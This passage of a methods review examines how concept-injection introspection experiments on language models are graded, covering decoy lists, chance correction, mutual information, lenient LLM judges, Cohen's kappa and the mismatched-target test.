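3. Claude Sonnet 4 receives the reply and the list, and returns the word most related to the reply.
4. The program marks the reply correct if Sonnet 4 returned the target.

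This procedure doesn't define "closely related". If the model answers "concealment" and the list contains "secrecy" along with "milk", "trumpets", "denim" and six similar words, Sonnet 4 should choose "secrecy". About a third of the lists also contain "masquerades" or "illusions", but "secrecy" should still be the closest match.

The target also can't bias the grader, because the grader sees it only as one of ten words. If "caverns" and "secrecy" are both on the list, the grader can't match both to a vague reply about something dark and hidden.

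Another advantage is a known chance rate. The target and the decoys come from the same 50 words, so an answer unrelated to the injected concept wins 10% of the time on average, whatever the grader's preferences. This holds for default guesses too. A model that always answers "apple" may be marked right whenever the target is "vegetables", but it loses on nearly all the other targets. The researcher can then estimate how often the answer picks out the target by more than luck:

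corrected rate = (measured rate − chance) / (1 − chance)

With ten candidates, a measured rate of 37% becomes 30%.

Lindsey ran 50 sentence-concept pairs at each layer and strength, and counted a trial as a success only if the model both named the concept and repeated the sentence exactly. All the Claude models scored well above 10% at their best settings, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 scored highest at the same layer as in the main experiment. The Opus models scored substantially lower without the instruction to answer immediately.

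However, 10% is a slightly low baseline for the best of many settings. A model that guesses gets at least ten of 50 names right about 2.5% of the time. If a researcher tried 50 independent settings, the model would reach that score by guessing in at least one of them about 70% of the time. The requirement to repeat the sentence makes lucky scores rarer, but a fairer comparison would still use the best score that guessing produces across the same settings.

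### The eight test answers against a list

The table gives the likely verdicts on the eight test answers, first with only unrelated decoys on the list and then with a close rival added. "All caps" was not one of the 50 words, so its row applies only if the researcher adds it.

| Target | Answer | Unrelated decoys | One close rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| secrecy | concealment, hiddenness or privacy | correct | correct (against "masquerades") |
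| all caps | loudness or shouting | correct | uncertain (against "trumpets") |
| poetry | language itself, or perhaps poetry | correct | correct (against "information") |
| ocean | denies an injection, then mentions a calm ocean | correct | correct (against "aquariums") |
| lightning | weather | correct | uncertain (against "snow") |
| cameras | phones | correct | wrong (against "phones") |
| peace | war | correct | uncertain (against "blood") |
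| trees | apple | correct | uncertain (against "vegetables") |

When the decoys are unrelated, every answer passes, including "war" for "peace" and even the "ocean" reply, because matching checks only the name. Lindsey did not need a separate check for detection in this experiment because he worded the question as if the model had a word in mind.

The same answer to the same injection can be right on one trial and wrong on the next, depending on which decoys happen to be in the list. For example, if the injected concept is "cameras" and the model answers "phones", the answer is wrong in the 18% of lists that have "phones" among the nine decoys. In the other 82%, the answer is probably matched to "cameras" and counted as right.

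### Near and distant decoys

A vague answer can score very well against distant decoys. Suppose a model answers "stone" whenever the injected concept is boulders, monoliths, quarries or caverns, all of which are on Lindsey's main list. Suppose the grader ranks those four, in that order, as the list's best matches for "stone". It will then pick the injected concept whenever none of the higher-ranked words is among the nine decoys.

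| Target | Better-fitting words | Wins against nine random decoys | Wins against all 49 other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| boulders | 0 | 100% | yes |
| monoliths | 1 | 82% | no |
| quarries | 2 | 66% | no |
| caverns | 3 | 54% | no |

The model averages 75% on these four concepts, although it has not told any of them apart. If the grader chooses from all 50 words, the score falls to 25%. It is also 25%, the chance rate, if the list contains only the four stone words.

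Research on decoding language from brain scans shows the same effect in real data. In *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) trained a program to turn a person's brain activity into a vector of meaning. They then tested whether the vector was a better fit for the sentence the person had read than for another sentence, a test that guessing would pass half the time. In one experiment with eight people, accuracy was 81% when the two sentences were on different topics, such as an accordion and a butterfly. It was 70% when they were about different subjects within the same topic, such as an accordion and a clarinet, and 68% when both came from the same passage, such as one about accordions.

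Decoys can also be too close to the target. If a researcher adds "privacy" to the list for "secrecy", the grader may match "concealment, hiddenness or privacy" to "privacy" and reject a good answer. Synonyms of the target therefore don't belong among the decoys. A sensible compromise is to report one score against random decoys and another against related but distinct concepts, such as "snow" and "frosts" for "lightning". The difference between the two scores shows how specific the model's names are.

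### When the tested model picks from the list

If the tested model picks its answer from a list, no one has to interpret its words. In *Latent Introspection*, the researchers injected one of nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming or music) into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model trained mainly for programming. They injected the concept's vector only while the model processed an opening message and a pre-written reply. They then removed it, showed the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection", and asked for the number of the injected one.

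An injected "love" vector makes a model more likely to write "love", which can pass for a correct answer in free naming. It doesn't make the model more likely to write a list number such as "3". The researchers also shuffled the list so that the number for love kept changing, repeated each trial with five different orders, and averaged the results.

The researchers read the probability of each digit from the model's activity at layer 62 of 64 instead of using its written answer. The information was generally strongest at that layer and dropped sharply in the last two, so the written answers would probably have been less accurate. The researchers also discarded the probability of "no injection" and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%, so even a model that strongly favoured "no injection" gets a score for its second choice. This makes the results closer to forced identification than to a spontaneous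 report.

A list can suggest answers the model would never have produced, so a model that could not have come up with "secrecy" may still recognise it among ten options. Models may also favour some options regardless of which concept was injected. In *Latent Introspection*, "programming" and "truth" together received 75% of all choices when the model was given the main prompt and a document arguing that models can introspect. "Programming" alone received 43.0%, which includes the trials that injected it, but the model also chose it in about 36% of the trials that injected one of the other eight concepts.

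Choosing decoys from a different source than the targets makes such preferences harder to correct. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to pick the injected concept from ten lettered options. Their pool held only nine decoys, so every question included all of them: apple, zest, laughter, intelligence, vibrant, sad, beach, pottery and jewelry. "Apple" is a common default guess, but it was never the right answer. They took their simple targets from Lindsey, whose list includes "sadness", so a question about that concept would have two reasonable answers, "sadness" and "sad".

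At the best setting, the model was right 18.2% of the time with ten options and 55.6% with two. After correction for chance, these become 9% and 11%, compared with 20% for free naming. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model can't identify the concept when it has to choose from a list, but their samples appear to be small, and the grading may also have lowered the scores. Across all settings, the model succeeded on only 2.3% of ten-option trials, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A coherence judge had to approve every reply, and one of its criteria was that the reply describe a mental state, so the single-letter answers the model was told to give could easily fail.

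### Mutual information

Accuracy ignores which wrong option the model chose. A measure that uses all the choices is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept:

I = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the share of trials on which the researcher injected concept i and the model chose concept j. P(i) is the overall share of trials on which the researcher injected i, and P(j) is the overall share on which the model chose j. The result is in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

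Suppose a researcher injects "milk" on half the trials and "trumpets" on the other half, and the model chooses correctly 80% of the time for both. Each kind of correct trial makes up 0.4 of the total and each kind of error 0.1. Each concept and each choice has an overall share of 0.5, so P(i) P(j) is always 0.25:

I = 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

A perfect model would score 1 bit. A model that always gave the same answer, such as "milk", would score 0 even though it would be right half the time.

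A model that chose "trumpets" on 80% of milk trials and "milk" on 80% of trumpet trials would also score 0.28 bits, although it would be right only 20% of the time. Mutual information measures whether the choice depends on the injected concept, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. The score therefore tests Lindsey's grounding requirement but not his accuracy requirement, and a study should report accuracy as well.

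With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. *Latent Introspection* reports these results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

| Prompt | Mutual information | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompt, which describes the injection correctly | 0.61 bits | 19% |
| Main prompt with a document arguing that models can introspect | 1.05 bits | 33% |
| Best prompt: poetic wording and a text on introspection in human psychology | 1.66 bits | 52% |

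For comparison, a model that always identified which of two equal groups a concept belonged to, but only the group, would score 1 bit, or 1.58 bits with three equal groups. The 1.66 bits is the highest score from 24 combinations of wording and document, so it probably overstates what a new prompt would achieve. But the lowest score was still 0.52 bits, so the finding that choices depend on the injected concept does not rest on picking the best prompt. The highest scores for two larger models were lower, at 0.92 bits for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.19 for Qwen2.5-72B.

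Accuracy varied widely between concepts, which the average does not show. With the best prompt, the model chose correctly on 99.9% of programming trials, 89% of death trials and 86% of truth trials, but it never identified cats or bread. With the main prompt and the document in favour of introspection, average accuracy over the nine concepts was about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing, and programming and truth accounted for nearly three quarters of that 30%. The model chose "death" less often on trials where that concept was injected (5.9%) than on the other trials (about 11%). The researchers acknowledge that nine hand-picked concepts are too few to show which kinds are easy to identify.

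### Ranking all the candidates

Matching gives no credit when the target comes second. With ranking, the grader orders all the candidates by how well they fit the answer, and the score depends on the target's position. Embedding similarity can supply the order without a threshold. Pereira and colleagues use this formula for a single answer, where n is the number of candidates:

rank accuracy = 1 − (rank − 1) / (n − 1)

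The score is 1 if the target comes first, 0 if it comes last, and 0.5 on average for a random order. If the answer is "stone" and the target, "quarries", ranks third of 50 candidates, the score is 1 − 2/49, or 0.96.

Ranking scores make performance look better than it is. Pereira and colleagues report an average score of 0.74 for single words among 180 candidates, which corresponds to a rank of about 48th for the right word. This is clear evidence of some information about the word, but it is far from naming the word correctly. A study of injected concepts that uses ranking should also report how often the target comes first.

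The choice of candidates matters here too. When Pereira and colleagues ranked a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, synonyms and category names competed with the words people had read. If a researcher injected "secrecy" and the model answered "concealment", this method would rank "concealment" above "secrecy", and the researcher would again have to decide which near misses to accept. Ranking only the concepts in the experiment avoids this.

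Answers with several names need a higher chance rate if the grader keeps only the best score. With three unrelated names, random ordering gives 0.75 on average instead of 0.5. Pereira and colleagues had the same problem because they scored each sentence by its best-ranked word. They simulated random rankings and found a median of 0.86 in one experiment, compared with 0.96 for the real data.

A stricter score counts an answer as correct only if it matches the true name better than it matches any other candidate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this score in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* to names that a language model writes for unlabelled measurements, such as the signals inside a car. The candidates are the true names of all the measurements in the same system. One of the methods the researchers compared gave the name "front left wheel speed" to four different signals,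 so at most one of the four can be correct. In an injection experiment with 50 equally frequent targets, a model that always answered "apple" would score no more than 2%.

### Brain decoding and ganzfeld experiments

Matching to candidates is common in brain decoding, where the output is rarely an exact copy of what the person saw or read. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* reports choosing the right word 20% of the time from a vocabulary of 50. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) generated free-form descriptions of videos from viewers' brain activity. Matching each description to 100 candidate videos identified the right one about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

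Horikawa also found that descriptions still identified videos reasonably well after he shuffled their words, though less well than the originals. Shuffling may make it unclear whether the bird ate the snake or the snake ate the bird, but the words still distinguish the video from one about cooking. A good match therefore shows that a description contains enough clues to pick out the right video from the candidates, not that everything in the description is true.

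Parapsychologists have used blind matching since the 1970s in ganzfeld experiments, which test for telepathy and similar effects. *Stage 2 Registered Report* (Tressoldi and Storm, 2024) describes the procedure. A participant wears translucent eye covers, listens to steady noise and says aloud whatever comes to mind. The participant or an outside judge then compares this report with the target, a randomly chosen picture or video clip, and several decoys. Staff who deal with the participant must not know the target until the comparison is over. With four choices, a random guess is right 25% of the time.

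Tressoldi and Storm analysed 78 studies and found hit rates about seven percentage points above chance. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* replies that a hit rate of 33% instead of 25% does not establish telepathy, because the experiments can't distinguish telepathy from competing explanations. Some critics have suggested that the randomisation was faulty, but other researchers dispute this. Injection experiments have an advantage because the researcher controls the cause and can remove it, but they need the same precautions: random targets, shuffled lists and a grader who doesn't know the answer.

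## How lenient grading inflates accuracy

Lenient graders mostly err by accepting wrong names. Most models in injection experiments give more wrong names than right ones, so false accepts can make up much of the score even when a grader accepts only one wrong name in twenty.

### The measured rate

Three quantities determine the rate a study reports:

- p is the true share of answers that name the right concept.
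- S is the share of right names that the grader accepts.
- f is the share of wrong names that the grader accepts.

The measured rate, q, is the sum of the right names and the wrong names that the grader accepts:

q = S·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a model names the right concept in 5% of its answers, and the grader accepts 98% of right names and 5% of wrong ones. Then q = 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.65%, nearly double the true rate. With the same grader, the inflation depends heavily on how often the model is right:

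| True rate | Measured rate | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | – |
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| 5% | 9.65% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 23.6% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 51.5% | 1.03 |
| 80% | 79.4% | 0.99 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw score is too high whenever the true accuracy p is below f/(f + 1 − S), where f is the fraction of wrong answers the grader accepts and S is the fraction of correct answers it accepts. For this grader the threshold is 71%, and most identification rates in injection experiments are far below that.

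The formula applies only to answers that name a concept. A denial contains no name for the grader to accept, so lenient grading inflates accuracy less for models that often deny an injection. If a model is right on 5% of trials, wrong on 35% and denies an injection on the other 60%, false accepts add 1.75 percentage points, compared with 4.75 if it had named a wrong concept instead of each denial. Forcing a model to name something on every trial therefore increases the inflation, even with the same grader.

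### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true rate:

p = (q − f)/(S − f)

In the example, (0.0965 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05) gives back 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction under its usual name, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The estimator dates from 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

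The correction becomes unstable when S − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If a lenient grader accepts 99% of right names and 69% of wrong ones, S − f is 0.30, and an error of one percentage point in q shifts the estimate by more than three points. If the grader accepts right and wrong names equally often, S − f is 0 and the formula is undefined. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites epidemiological work showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw score.

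When the true rate is low, even a good grader gives a reliable estimate only if we know f, the share of wrong answers it accepts, precisely. If the grader accepts 9.65% of all answers (q) and 98% of correct ones (S), the estimated true rate is 7.0% when f is 3%, but 1.8% when f is 8%. When f is 10%, the estimate is negative.

Researchers estimate S and f from answers that people have labelled, and the size of that sample limits the precision of the result. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

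variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S − f)²

Here n is the number of automatically graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled wrong and right names. With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labelled names of each kind, the 95% interval around the 5% estimate is about ±4.8 percentage points. When p is small, the term for S has little effect, so most of the labels should go to wrong names. A rule from Lee and colleagues would assign about 187 of the 200 labels to wrong names, which narrows the interval to ±3.8 points.

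### Why high agreement can hide the problem

A judge can double a model's score and still agree with people almost all the time. Suppose people find 50 right names among 1,000 answers, and the judge gives these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right names | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Wrong names | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

The judge and the human graders agree on 951 answers, or 95%. But the study would report 97 successes instead of 50, and nearly half of those 97 would be wrong answers.

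Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, shows some of the problem. The row and column totals give the agreement expected by chance. People accept 5% of the answers and the judge accepts 9.7%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.05 × 0.097 = 0.5% and both would reject 0.95 × 0.903 = 85.8%. The expected agreement is therefore 86.3%, and kappa follows:

κ = (0.951 − 0.863)/(1 − 0.863) = 0.64

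A kappa of 0.64 is substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb, so a reader who saw only kappa might not suspect that the count was almost twice the true count.

Kappa also depends on how many answers are correct. If half the answers were correct and the judge made errors at the same rates, kappa would be 0.93. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, reports two judges who agreed on 87% of cases but had a kappa of −0.05. Both judges marked nearly every case as a failure, so chance alone would have produced about the same agreement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found the same effect, known as the prevalence paradox, in judgements of rare violations by coding agents. A kappa from a sample with many correct names therefore can't be assumed to hold in an experiment with few.

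Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by S − f, which measures how well a judge preserves differences between models and doesn't depend on the share of right answers. However, the judge with the higher S − f can still give a less accurate raw rate. In one of their examples, the true rate was 8.3%. The judge they prefer had an S − f of 0.61 and would report about 20%, while the other had 0.49 and would report about 12%. A study of injected concepts should therefore report S and f separately.

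Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) give direct evidence in *Judging the Judges* that a judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to the accuracy of its scores. They had 11 language models and two string-matching rules grade short answers to trivia questions, a task on which people almost always agreed with each other. Some judges that matched the human verdicts on more than 90% of answers still gave scores more than ten percentage points away from the human scores.

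### Labelling a sample when right names are rare

If people labelled 297 of the 1,000 answers above at random, they would see about 15 right names and 14 false accepts. Sampling by the judge's verdict finds more than three times as many of each:

1. Take all 97 accepted answers and a random 200 of the 903 rejected ones.
2. Shuffle them together and hide the judge's verdicts, so that the annotators don't know which answers it accepted.
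3. Have at least two people label each answer under a written definition of a right name.
4. Count the right names among the accepted answers, then estimate the number among the rejected ones by multiplying their share in the sample by 903.

In this example the annotators would find 49 right names among the accepted answers and probably none among the 200 rejected ones they check. If they find none, up to about 1.5% of all rejected answers could still be right, which is 13 or 14 missed names. The true count would therefore be between 49 and about 63, which rules out 97. This method doesn't need the correction formula.

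A sample selected by the graders' verdicts needs to be weighted before it is used to estimate f, the share of wrong names a grader accepts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues drew half of their 307 audited pairs from answers that at least one automatic grader had accepted. In this sample, their embedding rule had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.96, which means it accepted about 20% of the wrong names. On a larger set of 2,469 answers labeled by a language-model judge, their figures imply a rate of about 7.5%. Some of the gap may come from the change of reference or the mix of models, but the first sample contained extra accepted answers by design, so applying its unweighted 20% to the whole experiment would overcorrect.

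The labelled answers can contain a different share of right names than the experiment's answers. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid as long as the grader's acceptance rate for right names and its acceptance rate for wrong names are each the same in both sets. A researcher with too few right names to estimate S could therefore add some from another model, but would first have to check that the grader treats the two models' answers alike.

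### Default guesses

Wrong names are concentrated on a few words, so a grader's overall error rate can depend on how it grades one or two of them. Lederman and Mahowald found that "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen3-235B's 4,733 wrong names and 21.3% of Llama 3.1 405B's. "Dog" made up another 6.0% and 5.0%, respectively.

"Apple" is not among the 821 target words, so a model that always said "apple" would score zero under exact matching. A lenient rule might accept it for "fruit", "juice", "lemon" or "salad", which would give the model a score above zero. The next table estimates that score from target words sorted by hand. The estimate is illustrative, and another reader would sort some words differently. The last column is for a model that claims a detection and names "apple" on 53.9% of trials, Qwen3-235B's highest detection rate at any layer.

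| Targets for which the grader accepts "apple" | Number of targets | "Apple" on every trial | "Apple" on 53.9% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruit, juice, lemon, banana, cherry, salad | 6 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| also other foods and plants, such as bread, pumpkin and trees | 26 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| also looser associations, such as garden, picnic and computer | 41 | 5.0% | 2.7% |

Lederman and Mahowald report identification rates from 0.7% to 13.9% across layers and models. A model with no information about the injected concept could match the lowest rate by saying "apple", but would fall far short of the highest.

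The number of rejected "apple" answers gives a rough estimate of how often the grader accepted "apple" as a default guess. If Qwen3-235B said "apple" equally often for every target and the grader accepted it for the 26 foods and plants, the 3,542 rejected answers imply about 116 accepted ones. These would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the identification rate over 61,575 trials, or somewhat more if garbled replies are excluded. Default guesses of "apple" therefore probably explain little of the model's overall identification rate.

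A model that always gives the same answer can score much higher on a shorter list of concepts. Lindsey's 50 main words include "trees", "vegetables", "sugar", "bread" and "milk", so if a grader accepted "apple" for any food or plant, a model that always said "apple" would score 10%. That is half the success rate of Opus 4.1, although there is no sign that Opus 4.1 relied on this guess. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' 150 targets include "apple" itself, so the default guess would be correct on one trial in 150 even under exact matching.

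When a model's default guess is also a target, its hit rate on that target can be very high. In *Latent Introspection*, the model chose "truth" on 95.6% of the trials where "truth" was injected, but also on about 24% of the trials where something else was injected.

Default guesses also vary with the prompt. With no injection, Qwen3-235B gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word" but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that labelling a trial "Trial 30" reliably makes Gemma-3-27B report detecting apples. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added a direction that made the same model more likely to report an injection. It then reported one on 83% of neutral images with no concept injected, and the concepts it named included "apple" and "happiness". Lindsey found that "apple" and "elephant" were the most common false reports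 from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals.

Ordinary control trials rarely reveal a model's naming habits, because most models say there was no injection and name no concept. Researchers should instead publish a count of every name the model gave on injection trials, including the names the grader accepted.

### The mismatched-target test

A researcher can measure the floor directly by grading real answers against the wrong targets:

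1. Collect the replies from the injection trials, and keep each reply exactly as the model wrote it.
2. Give each reply a target from another trial, chosen at random. Exclude pairs that share a target or differ only in form, such as "phone" and "phones".
3. Run the same grader with the same rubric, inserting the new target wherever the original one appeared.
4. Calculate the share of replies that the grader accepts. This is the rate of coincidental acceptance.
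5. Repeat with several random pairings and average the results.
6. Report this rate next to the ordinary score, separately for each model and condition.

The test covers default guesses, broad names such as "nature", and judges that accept a vague description as naming the target. It needs no human labels, and other researchers can run it on published replies.

Suppose a judge accepts 9.7% of answers when they are paired with their own targets and 4.0% when they are paired with mismatched ones. Using 4.0% for f and 98% for S, the corrected rate is (0.097 − 0.040)/(0.98 − 0.04), or about 6.1%. This is probably still too high, because real wrong answers are often closer to the target than randomly paired ones. A lenient judge accepts "weather" when the injected concept is "lightning", but rejects it when the same answer is paired with "trumpets". The mismatch test therefore usually gives a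 lower bound for f, and measuring how the judge treats near misses still requires people.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran a version of this test on Gemma-3-27B, and the grader accepted no answers in 150 trials, which is consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to about 2%. The model reported an injection in only about 67 of those trials, and for these the upper limit is about 4.5%. They paired each answer with an unrelated concept, whereas random pairing would sometimes match "dog" with "wolf", which is a harder test for a lenient grader.

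### Several guesses in one answer

Extra guesses raise the chance that a lenient grader will accept a name by coincidence, though names that overlap in meaning, such as "concealment, hiddenness or privacy", raise that chance less than unrelated ones.

One remedy is to score only the first name in a reply, or only the model's final answer. The choice could matter a good deal for Qwen3-235B. Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong names appeared about 12 words into a reply, while right names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. A first-name rule would mark a reply wrong if it began with "apple" and later switched to the target. A tight limit on reply length would also cut off more right names than wrong ones. Researchers should set the rule and the limit before the experiment, and apply both in the mismatched-target test.

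Sampling several replies per concept also raises the reported accuracy if the study counts a concept as identified after one success. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues sampled five replies for each of 150 concepts. Gemma-3-27B succeeded on 32.1% of the individual trials but identified 70 concepts, or 47%, at least once. Both figures are correct, but only the 32.1% can be compared with a success rate per trial.

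### The best of many settings

Researchers usually try many layers and strengths and report the best result. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 10% at each of 20 settings, and the researcher runs 50 trials at each. The best of the 20 scores will average about 18.5%, even with a perfect grader. The inflation is smaller when one setting really is much better than the rest, as Lindsey found for Opus 4.1.

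Running more trials reduces the inflation from picking the best layer. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts at five strengths for each layer of Qwen3-235B, up to 4,105 trials per layer. With that many trials, a rate of 13.9% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so picking the best of 15 layers probably adds less than one point to the rate.

Lenient grading can also lead a researcher to choose a less accurate setting. Suppose a model gives right names on 12% of trials and wrong names on 10% at one setting, and right names on 10% and wrong names on 60% at another. If the grader accepts 98% of right names (S) and 5% of wrong names (f), the measured rates are 12.3% and 12.8%. The researcher would choose the second setting, where the model names concepts more often but is right less often. Selecting the setting by exact matching, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did,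 makes this less likely. Testing the chosen setting on new concepts removes the bias from picking the highest score, but not the error from wrong names the grader accepts.

### When a comparison survives lenient grading

Many studies care less about the rate itself than about whether it is higher in one condition than in another. If the grader has the same S and f in both conditions, the measured difference is a shrunken version of the true one, as Collot and colleagues show:

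q₁ − q₂ = (S − f)(p₁ − p₂)

With S = 98% and f = 5%, a true difference of ten percentage points appears as 9.3 points. With S − f = 0.30, it appears as three points, which is harder to distinguish from noise, but the better condition still scores higher on average. Ratios can change more than differences. With S = 98% and f = 5%, true rates of 10% and 5% become 14.3% and 9.65%, so a twofold advantage shrinks to about 1.5-fold.

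A grading method can rank models correctly even when it grades individual answers poorly. Thakur and colleagues found that a simple search for the reference answer agreed only moderately with people on individual answers, yet ranked nine models almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.99). Its errors were fairly consistent across models.

Lenient grading can distort a comparison between two conditions when one produces longer or vaguer answers. Suppose the true rate is 5% in both conditions and the grader accepts 98% of correct answers, but it also accepts 2% of wrong answers in the first condition, where replies are one word, and 10% in the second, where replies are long. The measured rates are then 6.8% and 14.4%, so the second condition appears about twice as good. Even if its true rate were only 3%, it would score 12.6%, and the study would wrongly conclude that it was the better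 condition.

Even equal treatment of wrong names can distort a comparison if one condition produces many more of them. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared their main prompt with a control that used the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind:

| Grader | Asked about an injected thought | Asked for the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Language-model judge | 33.3% | 5.3% |
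| Embedding rule | 34.7% | 15.3% |

Under exact matching, the main prompt's success rate is more than nine times the control's, but under the embedding rule it is little more than twice the control's. The embedding rule accepted loose associations, and the gap probably shrank mainly because the control, which asked for a word on every trial, produced far more wrong names. In the control, the embedding rule accepted 15 more answers than the judge did, out of as many as 142 wrong ones. In the main condition, it accepted two more out of at most 17. Those shares are similar, though the second is based on very few answers. Here lenient grading hid part of a real difference, and the researchers reported exact or judged rates for the control.

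Correcting both conditions with a single pair of error rates can make the comparison between them worse. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two models, and S − f was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In part of the same case study, a correction that assumed equal error rates gave a clearly negative difference between the models when the true difference was positive. Researchers who compare conditions should therefore label answers from each condition and estimate S and f separately. Running the mismatched-target test in each condition is a first check that takes less work, but it can miss a difference in how the grader treats near misses.

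## How the grading rule affects conclusions about introspection

Researchers disagree about whether models can identify which concept was injected or only detect that something was injected. Much of the evidence is the names models give after claiming a detection, so the rule for grading those names can affect the conclusion.

Lederman and Mahowald argue for a content-agnostic hypothesis, in which a model has a real internal signal that something unusual has happened, but the signal doesn't identify the injected concept, so the model guesses. It guesses right only when the injected vector, which makes it more likely to talk about the concept, pushes it away from its default answer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people make up explanations of their mental processes after the fact.

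### The argument from wrong names

Their first experiment supports the hypothesis through an argument with two premises:

1. If detection were sensitive to content, a model's wrong names would tend to be related to the injected concept.
2. The wrong names are not related to the injected concept.
3. Therefore, detection is content-agnostic.

The second premise is about the names the judge marked wrong, but the rubric required the judge to accept any name in the target's semantic neighbourhood and reject only names with no connection to it. If a model answered "weather" after a "lightning" injection, for example, the judge would count the answer as correct, even though premise 1 predicts that a content-sensitive model would make errors like this. The names marked wrong are therefore unrelated to the target largely because of how the rubric defines a wrong answer.

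The table uses two made-up models, each giving 100 names, to show the problem. Model A's errors are mostly related to the target, while Model B mostly gives default guesses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Target word | 20 | 20 |
| Related name | 50 | 2 |
| Unrelated name | 30 | 78 |
| Wrong under the lenient rubric | 30, none related | 78, none related |
| Wrong under exact matching | 80, of which 50 related | 80, of which 2 related |

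Under the lenient rubric, premise 2 is true of both models. Exact matching would reveal the difference.

This analysis is based on the published prompt, which the judge may not always have followed. The paper and its appendices don't measure how closely each wrong name is related to the injected word, but they do compare the wrong names with the injected words on concreteness, emotional tone and frequency. With "apple" excluded, Qwen3-235B's 918 remaining wrong names were on average more concrete than the injected words (4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale) and more positive (6.59 against 5.79 on a nine-point scale). The model therefore tended towards concrete, pleasant words, but a wrong name can be more concrete than the injected word and still closely related to it, as "tears" is to "sadness".

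The published rates limit how many near misses the judge could have accepted, because each one counts toward the correct identification rate, which never exceeds 13.9% for Qwen3-235B. At the layer where that model detected the most injections (53.9%), it gave the target word or a related name in at most about 26% of detections. In the rest, it gave an unrelated name or no clear name. For Llama 3.1 405B, both rates peak at the same layer, and the share with the target word or a related name is 12.9/31.7, or about 41%. So a weaker version of premise 2 still holds, namely that most detections do not lead to the target word or a related name.

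The rubric also makes default guesses look more common among wrong names, because it counts near misses as correct. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen3-235B's wrong names. If the judge accepted 1,000 near misses, counting them as wrong would lower that share to about 62%.

Lederman and Mahowald could test premise 2 on the replies they already have. They would take every name other than the target word, including those the judge accepted, and measure how often these names are related to the target of their own trial. They would then repeat the measurement with targets from other trials. If the two rates were about the same, the premise would hold.

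Premise 1 is also doubtful. A model might detect the content of an injection and still answer "apple" because it defaults to that word so strongly. But related errors would not prove that detection is sensitive to content, because a "lightning" vector probably makes "weather" and "storm" more likely too. Strict regrading could therefore remove this argument for the content-agnostic hypothesis without showing that the hypothesis is false.

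### Three experiments that do not rely on wrong names

In their second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's pre-written "Ok" with the injected word, such as "Bread". Neither model claimed a detection on control trials, so the odd word alone was not enough to make them claim one. On injection trials, the word raised identification more than detection at every layer. The table lists the largest gains.

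| Model and measure | Layer | With "Ok" | With the concept word | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, detection | 75 | 22.7% | 34.1% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, identification | 35 | 6.1% | 23.8% | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, detection | 40 | 28.7% | 36.5% | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, identification | 40 | 8.1% | 17.4% | 9.3 |

The judge's leniency is unlikely to explain this pattern, since the hint is the target word itself and any grader would accept it. But the result for Llama is weaker than it looks. A reply counts as a correct identification only if it claims a detection, so each new detection gives the model another chance to name the word. If Llama named it every time, the new detections would account for 7.8 points of its 9.3-point gain in correct identifications. In Qwen3-235B, they can account for at most about 11 of the 17.7 points. The experiment shows that a model can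 take the name from the text, but it doesn't show where the name comes from when the text contains no hint.

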